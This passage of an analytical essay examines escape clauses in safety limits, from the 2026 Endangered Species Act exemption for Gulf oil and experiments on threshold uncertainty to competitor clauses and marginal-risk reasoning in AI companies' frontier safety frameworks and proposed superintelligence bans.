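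Hegseth also argued that lawsuits divert officials from approving permits, lead to tighter restrictions and discourage long-term investment. These costs may be real even if no one has lost a permit. They would be relevant to a cost ceiling, so someone applying Bishop's rule would want an estimate of them. In its complaint on behalf of the group Healthy Gulf and others, Earthjustice argues that the finding contained no evidence of an irreconcilable conflict between the Act and Gulf production, though Section 7(j) doesn't explicitly require such a conflict.

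### The lawsuits

The Center for Biological Diversity sued on 18 March to stop the committee from meeting. On 27 March, Judge Rudolph Contreras, in Washington, refused to block the meeting, partly because he thought his court probably lacked jurisdiction. After the vote, the group amended its complaint to challenge the exemption. The Natural Resources Defense Council also sued, and its *First Amended Complaint for Vacatur and Declaratory Relief* (2026) challenges both the committee's vote and Hegseth's finding.

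The exemption also ended two disputes about the science. A federal judge in Louisiana had ordered the fisheries agency to redo its opinion on Rice's whale, but he withdrew the order in late April because of the exemption (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Drops Order to Redo Whale Study After 'God Squad' Action*, 2026). On 24 June, Judge Deborah Boardman in Maryland dismissed environmental groups' challenge to the 2025 opinion (Farah, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*, 2026). Noe, Petersen and colleagues explain that the court saw no live controversy left to decide (*Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas*, 2026). So the exemption removed both the duty to protect the whales and a legal reason to find out how much danger they are in.

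The main dispute in the remaining cases was which court should hear them. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff’s Amended Complaint* (2026) that section 7(n) of the Act sends challenges to exemptions directly to the courts of appeals. NRDC replied that the provision could not apply to an exemption that exceeded the committee's powers.

Contreras sided with the government on 23 November and dismissed the case brought by Healthy Gulf, the Sierra Club and three other groups. Mike-DefendAnimals reports that Contreras held that a claim about skipped procedures still belongs in an appeals court, and that the Justice Department counted this as the third such dismissal, after those on 16 and 20 November. None of the dismissals decided whether the exemption is lawful. Related cases are pending together before the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which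 covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

The appeals court could still overturn the exemption. In the Oregon timber case, the judges could check whether the committee had followed detailed rules about evidence and hearings. If section 7(j) waives those rules, a court has much less to check, and judges are usually reluctant to second-guess a defence secretary about national security.

### The decisions that never reached the committee

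Most of the Act's effect on federal projects comes through consultation. Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li (2015), in *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision of the US Endangered Species Act*, examined all 88,290 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded from January 2008 to April 2015. Officials settled 81,461 informally and 6,829 through the formal process. Only two ended in a finding of jeopardy, and the agency didn't stop or extensively alter any project because of such a finding. The median informal consultation took 13 days and the median formal one took 62.

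One explanation for the fall in jeopardy findings is that the rule works. Agencies know what the Act requires, so they move a road or change the season of construction before anyone writes an opinion. The Colorado and Virgin River studies, which found that protecting fish had very small economic effects, are consistent with this. The other explanation is that wildlife officials are reluctant to find jeopardy. The General Accounting Office, as Congress's auditor was then called, reported that roughly one formal consultation in ten ended in a jeopardy finding around 1990. Better planning may explain only part of the very large fall since then.

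The regulations leave reluctant officials some discretion. A project jeopardises a species if it would "reduce appreciably" the species' chances of survival and recovery in the wild, but nobody has defined "appreciably" as a number. Suppose ten projects each lower a species' chance of survival by 2 percent of what it was before. An official could reasonably call each reduction too small to count, but together they lower it by about 18 percent. In a 2008 case about dams on the Columbia River, a federal appeals court warned against this kind of "slow slide into oblivion".

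Governments can also change the rules for judging harm, which can affect thousands of projects without exempting any of them. In 2019 the first Trump administration allowed wildlife agencies to consider promised mitigation that nobody was bound to carry out, and redefined the "destruction or adverse modification" of critical habitat. A federal court struck down these and other changes on 30 March 2026, the day before the committee's vote on the Gulf, but the government had already proposed to bring most of them back (Troutman 2026).

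### Has the Act prevented extinctions?

NRDC credits the Act with preventing the extinction of 99 percent of the species listed under it. Nearly all listed species still exist, but some would have survived without the law.

In *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (2019), Noah Greenwald and colleagues counted four species confirmed extinct after gaining protection, another 22 possibly extinct, and 39 fully recovered. They estimated that the Act had prevented about 291 extinctions. The estimate depends on the assumed extinction rate without protection, and halving that rate would cut the estimate by about half or more. Several of the researchers worked for the Center for Biological Diversity.

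Paul Ferraro and colleagues (2007), in *The effectiveness of the US endangered species act*, compared listed species with similar unlisted ones. Listing helped when it came with substantial public money, but without that money listed species did worse on average, possibly because landowners had a reason to destroy habitat before regulators intervened. The Act has very probably saved some species, but nobody has shown how many survived because of the jeopardy rule rather than spending, captive breeding or the ban on hunting.

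### Where the standard gave way

If the standard was weakened before 2026, this happened far more through consultation than through the escape clause. The committee's exemptions affected almost nothing, while wildlife officials made tens of thousands of judgements about how much harm was acceptable. It is unknown how many of those judgements were too lenient, because the consultation records show what officials decided but not what later happened to the species. A few overly lenient judgements would be enough to do more damage than the Grayrocks exemption did.

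An official who doesn't want to stop a project has good reason to find that it doesn't jeopardize a species, because granting an exemption means admitting in public that the species may disappear. A demanding escape clause can therefore lead officials to weigh costs when making what is supposed to be a scientific judgement, just as the farmers' objections in the phosphorus example weakened the threshold itself.

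With one vote, the 2026 exemption removed the duty to consult across a major oil region for decades. Hegseth needed neither a wildlife agency's finding that the whales were safe nor the committee's agreement that oil was worth more than the whales. Harvard EELP's *CleanLaw EP113 Transcript* (2026) describes the move as a way around the committee's normal procedure. The argument for this exemption might also cover offshore drilling elsewhere, or fishing and water projects, which the Congressional Research Service lists as possible next cases. President Trump has directed the committee to meet every three months.

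## Do people and groups keep to such limits?

Congress relaxed its nearly absolute rule on endangered species soon after the Supreme Court used it to stop a dam. Many people similarly relax their own limits when researchers ask them what they would never give up. Groups can also fail to keep to a limit even when every member would be better off if they kept to it.

### Refusing to put a price on a forest

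When economists ask people what they would pay to protect nature, they assume that people will trade it for money at some price. Someone who won't trade it at any price has lexicographic preferences, meaning that person gives nature strict lexical priority over money.

In *Preferences, Information and Biodiversity Preservation*, Spash and Hanley (1994) surveyed 125 students in Scotland and 198 members of the public. They asked people to imagine that loggers were about to fell Crannoch Wood, a Highland pine forest with rare birds and pine martens, and that only donations could save it. Each person named the most they would pay, and those who would pay nothing gave a reason. Later questions asked whether wild animals, plants or ecosystems had a right to protection, and whether that right held "irrespective of what this costs society".

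Among the public, 148 people (75 percent) said that the right held whatever the cost. But 102 of them had offered money for the wood, and the average offer across the whole sample was only about £8. The other 46, or 23 percent of the sample, had offered nothing, and Spash and Hanley classed them as having lexicographic preferences. Spash and Hanley also discuss a 1991 US survey by Stevens and colleagues about eagles, turkeys, coyotes and salmon, which put the share of people with such preferences at around 25 percent. That figure is shaky, since about 70 percent of the answers fitted neither lexicographic preferences nor standard economic theory.

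Spash and Hanley think that some survey respondents offer nothing for a forest to protest against the idea that a species' right to exist is for sale. On this view, the refusal is a sign that they put the forest first, although someone with a strict priority should give everything they can spare. Other researchers treat such refusals as a flaw in the survey, which a better question might remove.

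The most common reason for refusing, which 31 people gave, was that the law should protect biodiversity and people shouldn't have to pay for it. Some of them may have put the forest above everything else, while others may only have thought that the government should pay. Spash and Hanley could have learned more by asking how much compensation people would accept for losing the wood, but they lacked the money to do so. People who objected only to paying might have named a figure, while those who put the forest above everything else would have refused any sum.

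The survey was even less suited to finding a bounded priority. Its only examples of cost were things like lost timber and fencing, so someone who would protect wildlife at great but limited expense would probably have answered that cost didn't matter. Stevens and colleagues did allow for a limit, by supposing that people put wildlife first only once they have some minimum income. A person with £15,000 a year who felt unable to live on less than £14,000 would then pay up to £1,000. Someone already at the minimum would offer nothing, yet would refuse any payment for the loss of a species. Such a limit could explain some of the small and zero offers, but Spash and Hanley did not measure anyone's minimum income.

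Many people were also probably forming their opinions as they answered. About 71 percent of the public said a standard definition of biodiversity was totally unfamiliar to them.

The refusals still matter for policy. Spash (1998), in *Investigating Individual Motives for Environmental Action*, describes a debate between those who would base environmental policy on individual choice and those who would override it because disaster is close and the science is complex. Cost-benefit analysis is supposed to be based on individual choice, but an analyst who discards the answers of people who won't trade, or records them as zero, ignores what those people chose.

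### Values that people call absolute

Psychologists use the term "protected values" for things people say they would not trade for any benefit. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Leshner ran seven experiments to test how firmly people hold them.

In one study, researchers read 13 actions to 50 students and asked which were unacceptable however great the benefits. On average, students rejected 57 percent of the actions outright. About 36 percent rejected building a dam that threatened many fish with extinction, but when pressed, 72 percent of those students could think of a benefit that might justify it. Thinking of an exception often didn't change their minds, however. Across all 13 actions, students withdrew only about a tenth of their outright rejections.

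In the next experiment, another 50 people could choose from a wider range of answers. In 38 percent of their answers, they said they could imagine no case in which the action was acceptable. In 28 percent, they called it unacceptable as a general rule but wanted exceptions "if we are sure enough", which is close to a bounded lexical rule. These people were also mostly students, so the percentages are weak evidence about the wider public, but they show that both kinds of priority are common.

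The most revealing experiment varied the size of the risk. Forty-nine people imagined they were officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. Its possible benefits ranged from lower farming costs to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, and its possible harms ranged from rare stomach aches to the extinction of several species. Baron and Leshner counted a value as protected if the person said the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or unacceptable even then. The table shows how often people approved the wheat.

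| Chance of harm | No protected value, benefit certain | Protected value, benefit certain | Protected value, 10% chance of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% | 13% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% | 1% |

If people had applied their protected values strictly, the last two columns would contain only zeros. Instead, they approved the wheat 43 percent of the time when the harm was very unlikely and the benefit certain, though they still refused it more often than not. Because the figures are averages, the gradual decline down the column could reflect either ordinary weighing of costs and benefits or a group of people who each had a different fixed limit.

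People might treat a chance of 1 in 10 million as zero, but that can't be the whole explanation. Baron and Leshner tested this by also varying the number of times the harm would occur, from 1 to 125. People with protected values often say that the amount of harm makes no difference, but in this experiment it influenced them about as much as it influenced everyone else.

Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* suggests that some of them are exaggerated moral rules, perhaps because people haven't imagined cases where breaking them would be acceptable. The wheat experiment supports this. In 11 percent of the cases where the only harm was a stomach ache for one eater in a million, people still gave answers that counted as absolute, though few of them can have meant those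 answers literally.

This is some evidence that a bounded rule matches many people's considered views better than a strict one. It doesn't show where a government should set the cost ceiling, because the answers changed with the wording and with the examples that came to mind. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, had already warned that people often judge how important a thing is and ignore how much of it is at stake.

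### A game with a known edge

People who agree on a limit still have to share the cost of keeping to it. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this problem through a game that 400 students in Germany played in groups of ten. They used poker chips to stand for cuts in emissions but didn't tell the players so.

Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each of the ten players €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, a catastrophe cost each player €15. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged to buy a number of chips, but neither was binding.

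When everyone knows the threshold is 150, the obvious plan is for each player to buy 15 chips for €6. A player who skips the last chip saves about €1 and loses €15, so nobody has a reason to cheat as long as the others do their part.

In another version, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a spinning wheel picked it after everyone had paid. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each player, plus the usual €0.05, so a €1 chip returns only €0.20 to its buyer but €2 to the ten players together. The group therefore does best by buying all 200 chips, but a self-interested player won't buy any of the €1 chips.

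The results largely fit this reasoning. When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided the catastrophe, and in each of the two failures a single player had bought far fewer chips than promised. Ten of the successful groups knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and this made no noticeable difference. When the threshold was uncertain, all 20 groups suffered the catastrophe. In the version where only the threshold was uncertain, players proposed an average of 166 chips, pledged about 158 and bought 77.

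### How much uncertainty is too much?

By the same calculation, if the threshold lies in a range w chips wide, an expensive chip is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to its buyer. This exceeds the chip's €1 price only if w is less than about 15.8. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this cutoff by comparing five ranges with the same midpoint, using ten groups for each.

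| Where the threshold could be | Value of a €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 was enough to make cooperation fail. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same games, which leaves the middle three rows as the new evidence.

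Uncertainty did less damage in games with several rounds. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011), in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, gave each member of a six-person group €40 and let them contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90 percent of the money they had left. All ten groups that knew the threshold was €120 reached it.

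In the other versions, the threshold could be anything from €0 to €240. When players knew the odds, 2 groups in 10 contributed at least €120. When they didn't, 1 in 10 did so in one version and none in the other. In one version, a participant left the room and arranged 50 balls in any pattern, which set the odds without anyone knowing them. This is close to Knightian uncertainty, and contributions under it were especially low and erratic. A group's total depended heavily on its first-round contributions. One group that put in €6 in the first round contributed €26 overall, while another that began with €14 reached €118.

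Missing €120 wasn't always a mistake, though. When every threshold was equally likely, a group's expected earnings were highest at €100.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, repeated the ten-round game with 240 people in Australia and added a warning halfway through. Groups avoided catastrophe 90 percent of the time when the threshold was known to be $120, but had an average chance of 42 percent when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 made no real difference (38 percent), while one that narrowed it to $108–132 raised the chance to 61 percent. Contributions clearly rose after the more precise warning, but with only ten groups in each version, the higher chance of success could have been luck.

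The groups that received the narrower warning could have made themselves completely safe by contributing $132, or $22 each. Only two of the ten did. At $20 each, players had an even chance of keeping $20 or $2, worth $11 on average, while at $22 each they would have kept $18 for certain. Groups contributed $124 on average, almost exactly the point at which giving another dollar no longer benefits the giver financially.

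### Standards without a natural penalty

These results are discouraging for the safe minimum standard, because Ciriacy-Wantrup designed it for thresholds that nobody can locate. Following his advice to stay out of the critical zone would have meant buying 200 chips in the first game or contributing $132 in the Australian one. Groups could afford either choice, and it was the best one for them collectively, so they could not have claimed that the cost was intolerable. The groups failed because each member wanted someone else to pay.

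Announcing a standard doesn't solve this problem. If the target is 200 chips, a group that stops at 199 is only slightly less safe, so missing the target doesn't frighten people the way a known cliff edge does. A government or a treaty has to add its own penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed outside it. If a country loses more from the restrictions than it gains from leaving the work to others, it will want to join as long as the others do.

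Groups can also try to find out where the threshold is. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) models players who can pay to learn its location before deciding whether to cooperate. This information can help or hurt the group, depending on the risk and the distribution of possible thresholds. False information does harm, especially when it starts with the best-connected players. Nobody has yet tested these model results on people in this form.

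The main contrary evidence comes from people who depend on a shared resource. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, ran a fishing game with 256 fishers on Colombia's Caribbean coast. Groups of four, who could talk to each other, shared a stock of 50 fish and earned money for each one they caught. In some groups, whenever the stock fell below 28 fish, a climate event would or might slow its recovery. Fishers in those groups caught less than fishers in the other groups, even when they didn't know the odds of the event, and cooperation did not break down.

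Rocha and colleagues conclude that telling people about uncertainty is more useful for policy than locating tipping points exactly. Their experiment doesn't support going that far, because the fishers always knew the dangerous level was 28 and were unsure only whether it would matter. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups also coped well when they knew the threshold and were unsure about the damage, so the two results are compatible.

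### From players to governments and companies

Experiments like these are good at isolating a cause. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups faced the same prices and the same average threshold, so the difference in their behaviour very probably came from what they knew about the threshold. The success rates are much weaker evidence about real institutions. In *Sociocultural heterogeneity in a common pool resource dilemma*, for example, fishers from one village cooperated more in a game than fishers from another, although reports describe the first village's real fishing as less sustainable.

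Governments may keep to limits better than the players did, because they can negotiate for years, punish cheating and pass laws that bind everyone, which the players could not. Companies may do worse than the players. A player who held back lost a few euros but gave nobody else an advantage, whereas a company that holds back, such as an AI developer, may lose business to its competitors.

The dividing line in Barrett and Dannenberg's formula also moves in proportion to the size of the loss. If the catastrophe had cost each player €150 instead of €15, the line would have been at about 158 chips, and even the widest range would have been narrow enough to make cooperation worthwhile. A real catastrophe could be far worse than any loss in a laboratory, which might make governments more careful than the students in the experiment. But the formula uses the loss that each decision-maker expects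 to bear, and an official who doubts the danger, or who will have left office before it arrives, may expect to bear very little.

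## Which limits on catastrophic AI risk have escape clauses?

Competition gives AI companies a reason to write exceptions into their own safety limits. The leading companies publish these limits in frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" means the most capable AI models. A framework typically names a dangerous capability and the safeguards the company should have in place once a model reaches it.

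Like an environmental law, a framework can have an escape clause based on cost or a release condition based on safety. It can also have a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards because other companies lack them.

A company that uses a competitor clause is arguing that its safeguards would achieve too little. Suppose a safeguard costs a company 10 and would prevent expected harm of 100 if nobody else were building such models. If a rival is about to release an equally capable model without protection, the same safeguard might prevent harm of only 5. It still costs 10, so it no longer looks worthwhile. The company's accountants can estimate that cost, but nobody can estimate the reduced benefit without knowing what the rival will do.

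### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks from the company's Claude models, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, has four thresholds:

- models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons;
- models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind;
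- heavily used AI systems that could carry out sabotage and so make a later catastrophe more likely;
- models that could automate or dramatically speed up research, for now AI research.

Anthropic will consider the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also do so if the pace of AI progress doubles, or is expected to double, to two years' normal progress in one, plausibly because of automation. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the pace would make it 81-fold (9 × 9). AI tools that only keep progress from slowing don't count.

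For each threshold, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are release conditions, such as that a developer should make a strong argument that its models won't make attacks significantly more likely. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. Its own plans for the research threshold include better security, monitoring all internal AI development and testing its models for dangerous tendencies, but they don't require it to stop development.

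Firm commitments to delay appear only in an appendix and cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

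The appendix contains no commitment to delay when rivals are close behind and have weak safeguards. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but this doesn't oblige it to pause. The missing commitment matters because close competition seems to be normal. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

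One commitment in the appendix mentions cost. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. This is the closest the policy comes to a cost ceiling, with the competitor's cost as the limit. But the ceiling applies only to a duty to try, and Anthropic doesn't promise to delay anything in the meantime.

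Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. That is a cost-benefit judgement, and the policy doesn't specify how much extra weight safety should get. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. If the decision depends heavily on a comparison with competitors' risks, the board and the trust must approve it.

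The public sees a redacted report, and at least 200 employees see the full one. An outside reviewer must examine any report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out information important for judging the risk. This procedure is more demanding than the national security exemption in the Endangered Species Act, which required only one official's finding. However, the reviewer can only comment, and Anthropic's own governing bodies still make the decision.

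### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) aims to prevent severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Models with "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, need safeguards before release. Models with "Critical" capability, which could open up new routes, also need safeguards during development. OpenAI is supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would be enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

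In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described its April 2025 Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a then unreleased model. Astra models have since become available to the public. The framework allows this if the safeguards are sufficient, so the protection depends on how OpenAI judges sufficiency. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the framework doesn't specify how confident the company must be in its safeguards and so "isn't much of a commitment".

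Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a severe risk without additional safeguards. The previous version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), allowed general release of such a model once an internal governance body accepted the argument that it was safe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version, calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement.

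Google's promise to tell governments about dangerous models is also weak. Google DeepMind (2025) said it would "aim to" share information with the authorities if a model reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. It would do so where sharing helped the development of safe AI, which leaves the company a lot of discretion.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more legal weight, because companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company that signs may release a model only if it finds the risk acceptable, but it defines acceptable risk itself, in advance and with a safety margin. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards,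 restrict the model or keep it off the market. It must also send its safety framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office.

| Framework | What triggers the limit | What can lift or relax it | Who decides | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four capability thresholds | A strong safety argument in some competitive situations; otherwise a judgement that benefits justify risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes the board and trust | Board, trust, staff and, with redactions, the public |
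| OpenAI | High or Critical capability | Sufficient safeguards, or a competitor clause | Company leadership, advised by an internal group | The public, if OpenAI uses the competitor clause |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | An accepted argument that the model is safe | Internal governance bodies | Governments, in some cases |
| EU Code | Risk levels that each company defines | A finding that the risk is acceptable | The company | The EU's AI Office |

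None of these documents sets a cost ceiling in Bishop's sense. Cost can still influence the decisions, because the people who judge whether the safeguards are sufficient also know what a delay would cost. Officials applying the Endangered Species Act were in a similar position when they decided whether a project jeopardised a species.

### How the competitor clauses changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was close to an unconditional rule. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The policy allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, and only after Anthropic had consulted governments. The example it gave was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly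 that a global catastrophe was imminent.

By October 2024, a footnote in Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer, even an ordinary competitor, passed a dangerous threshold or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

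In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around this problem by separating its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It argued that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic now describes its earlier policy as a commitment to keep risk acceptable whether or not others did the same. That description overlooks the exception in the footnote, but the new policy did make that exception part of its basic design.

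OpenAI's original 2023 framework had no competitor clause. The 2025 version lets the company adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it set no conditions like OpenAI's.

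OpenAI's clause is the narrowest of these because it applies only after a specified event has happened and requires a public announcement. But the promise to remain more protective than the other developer sets no fixed minimum. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 90 out of 100 and the other developer's scored 20, OpenAI could drop to 21 and keep that promise. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

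A company can also change its framework instead of using an exception. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them in 2026. Its board approves changes after consulting the trust, whereas exempting the Tellico Dam took an act of Congress. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, and California law requires large developers to publish their frameworks and explain material changes. These rules prevent secret changes, but a company can still weaken its own limits.

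### Marginal risk and a moving baseline

Competitor clauses depend on marginal risk, which is the risk an AI system adds to a baseline such as the systems already available. Suppose existing systems create a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year, and a new model would raise it to 2.1 percent. A limit of 0.2 percentage points on marginal risk would allow any company to release the model, even though a 1 percent limit on total risk would prevent every company from releasing it.

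Total risk can keep rising while every step looks acceptable, as when many projects each harm a species slightly. If ten models each add 0.2 percentage points, the yearly chance of catastrophe doubles from 2 to 4 percent, even though every company kept to the limit. If the limit were a tenth of the current baseline instead of a fixed amount, it would grow with each release, and ten releases could raise the chance to about 5.2 percent.

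Marginal risk analysis can also leave out avoidable danger. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and the same attackers would use whichever was available. The chance of an attack is 0.5 percent if one or both companies release their models, and zero if neither does. Given that the other will release, each company can truthfully say that its own model adds no risk, but together the two models add the whole 0.5 percent. Anthropic's policy defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes account of risks "unavoidably posed" by other AI systems. In this example, the risk is unavoidable only as long as the companies can't agree not to release.

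The comparison is still reasonable, because a company that withholds a fairly safe model makes things worse if its users switch to a more dangerous one. This argument is strongest when the rival's model is already public and nobody can recall it. It is weaker when the rival is still deciding how fast to move, because a company's own releases can make its rivals hurry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field", although he thinks a leading company can also pull others towards better safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's strategy leads others to race towards superintelligence too, which is not worth it if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

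Fixing the baseline at a past date prevents some of this drift. Anthropic judges whether a model can replace scarce weapons experts by comparing it with the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline for its threshold on helping novices with biological weapons. A dangerous capability therefore still counts as dangerous after every rival has it. But a fixed baseline helps only with recognising the danger, because Anthropic may compare itself with its current competitors when it decides whether to go ahead anyway.

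Anthropic's policy requires it to admit publicly when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is small. If it relies on marginal risk while the industry's total risk is high, it must also explain how its safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The policy requires these disclosures but sets no limit on the total risk.

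Limiting total risk would require a stated tolerance, such as a maximum yearly probability of a catastrophe of a given size. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Almost none of the companies had a numerical risk tolerance or said what level of capability would make them pause development. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that combined the best existing practices from all twelve would have scored 52 percent.

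The low scores reflect standards taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have far more experience of accidents. A company that set a tolerance of one in 10,000 a year would still have trouble proving it had met that limit. That is a reason to back up the number with required practices, as Ciriacy-Wantrup did for soil. The missing thresholds for pausing are harder to excuse, because a company doesn't need to know the probability of catastrophe to specify a test result that would make it stop. The assessment predates the current Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks, so its scores don't apply to them directly.

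### Proposed bans and speed limits

Other people want limits that companies couldn't set aside themselves. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence would be developed safely and controllably.

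The scientific condition is a release condition. The public one goes further, because people might reject a technology that experts considered safe. The statement has no escape clause for large sacrifices and no competitor clause, so the ban would hold however many medical advances people had to give up, and even if another country broke it. But the ban covers only superintelligence, so companies could still build anything less capable. The statement doesn't specify who would decide that a consensus existed. If a few respected scientists disagreed, supporters and opponents could each claim that the evidence supported them.

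In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress. According to a November article in the magazine *Reason*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Banning precursors resembles staying out of Ciriacy-Wantrup's critical zone, since nobody knows exactly where superintelligence begins. But the wider the margin, the more useful and possibly harmless systems it bans. *Reason* complained that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use.

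Amodei's November 2026 essay rejects both a ban and a general pause. He argues that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are large, and companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and slower development of frontier AI.

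*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes details of a proposal under which the government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. The government would have to follow a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially.

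If the agency blocked a model, the company could presumably go ahead once it had reduced the risk. The waiting period, by contrast, ends on a set date whether or not anyone has shown that the model is safe. It is easy for companies to plan around and gives evaluators time to find problems, but it protects people only if the evaluators find them in time or the agency extends the wait. "Unacceptable risk" is as open to interpretation as Bishop's "unacceptably large" cost, so much would depend on how the agency interpreted it.

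The proposals would also leave companies liable for harm. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care. A company allowed to release a model would therefore still have a reason to keep its safeguards strong, at least against harms it could afford to pay for.

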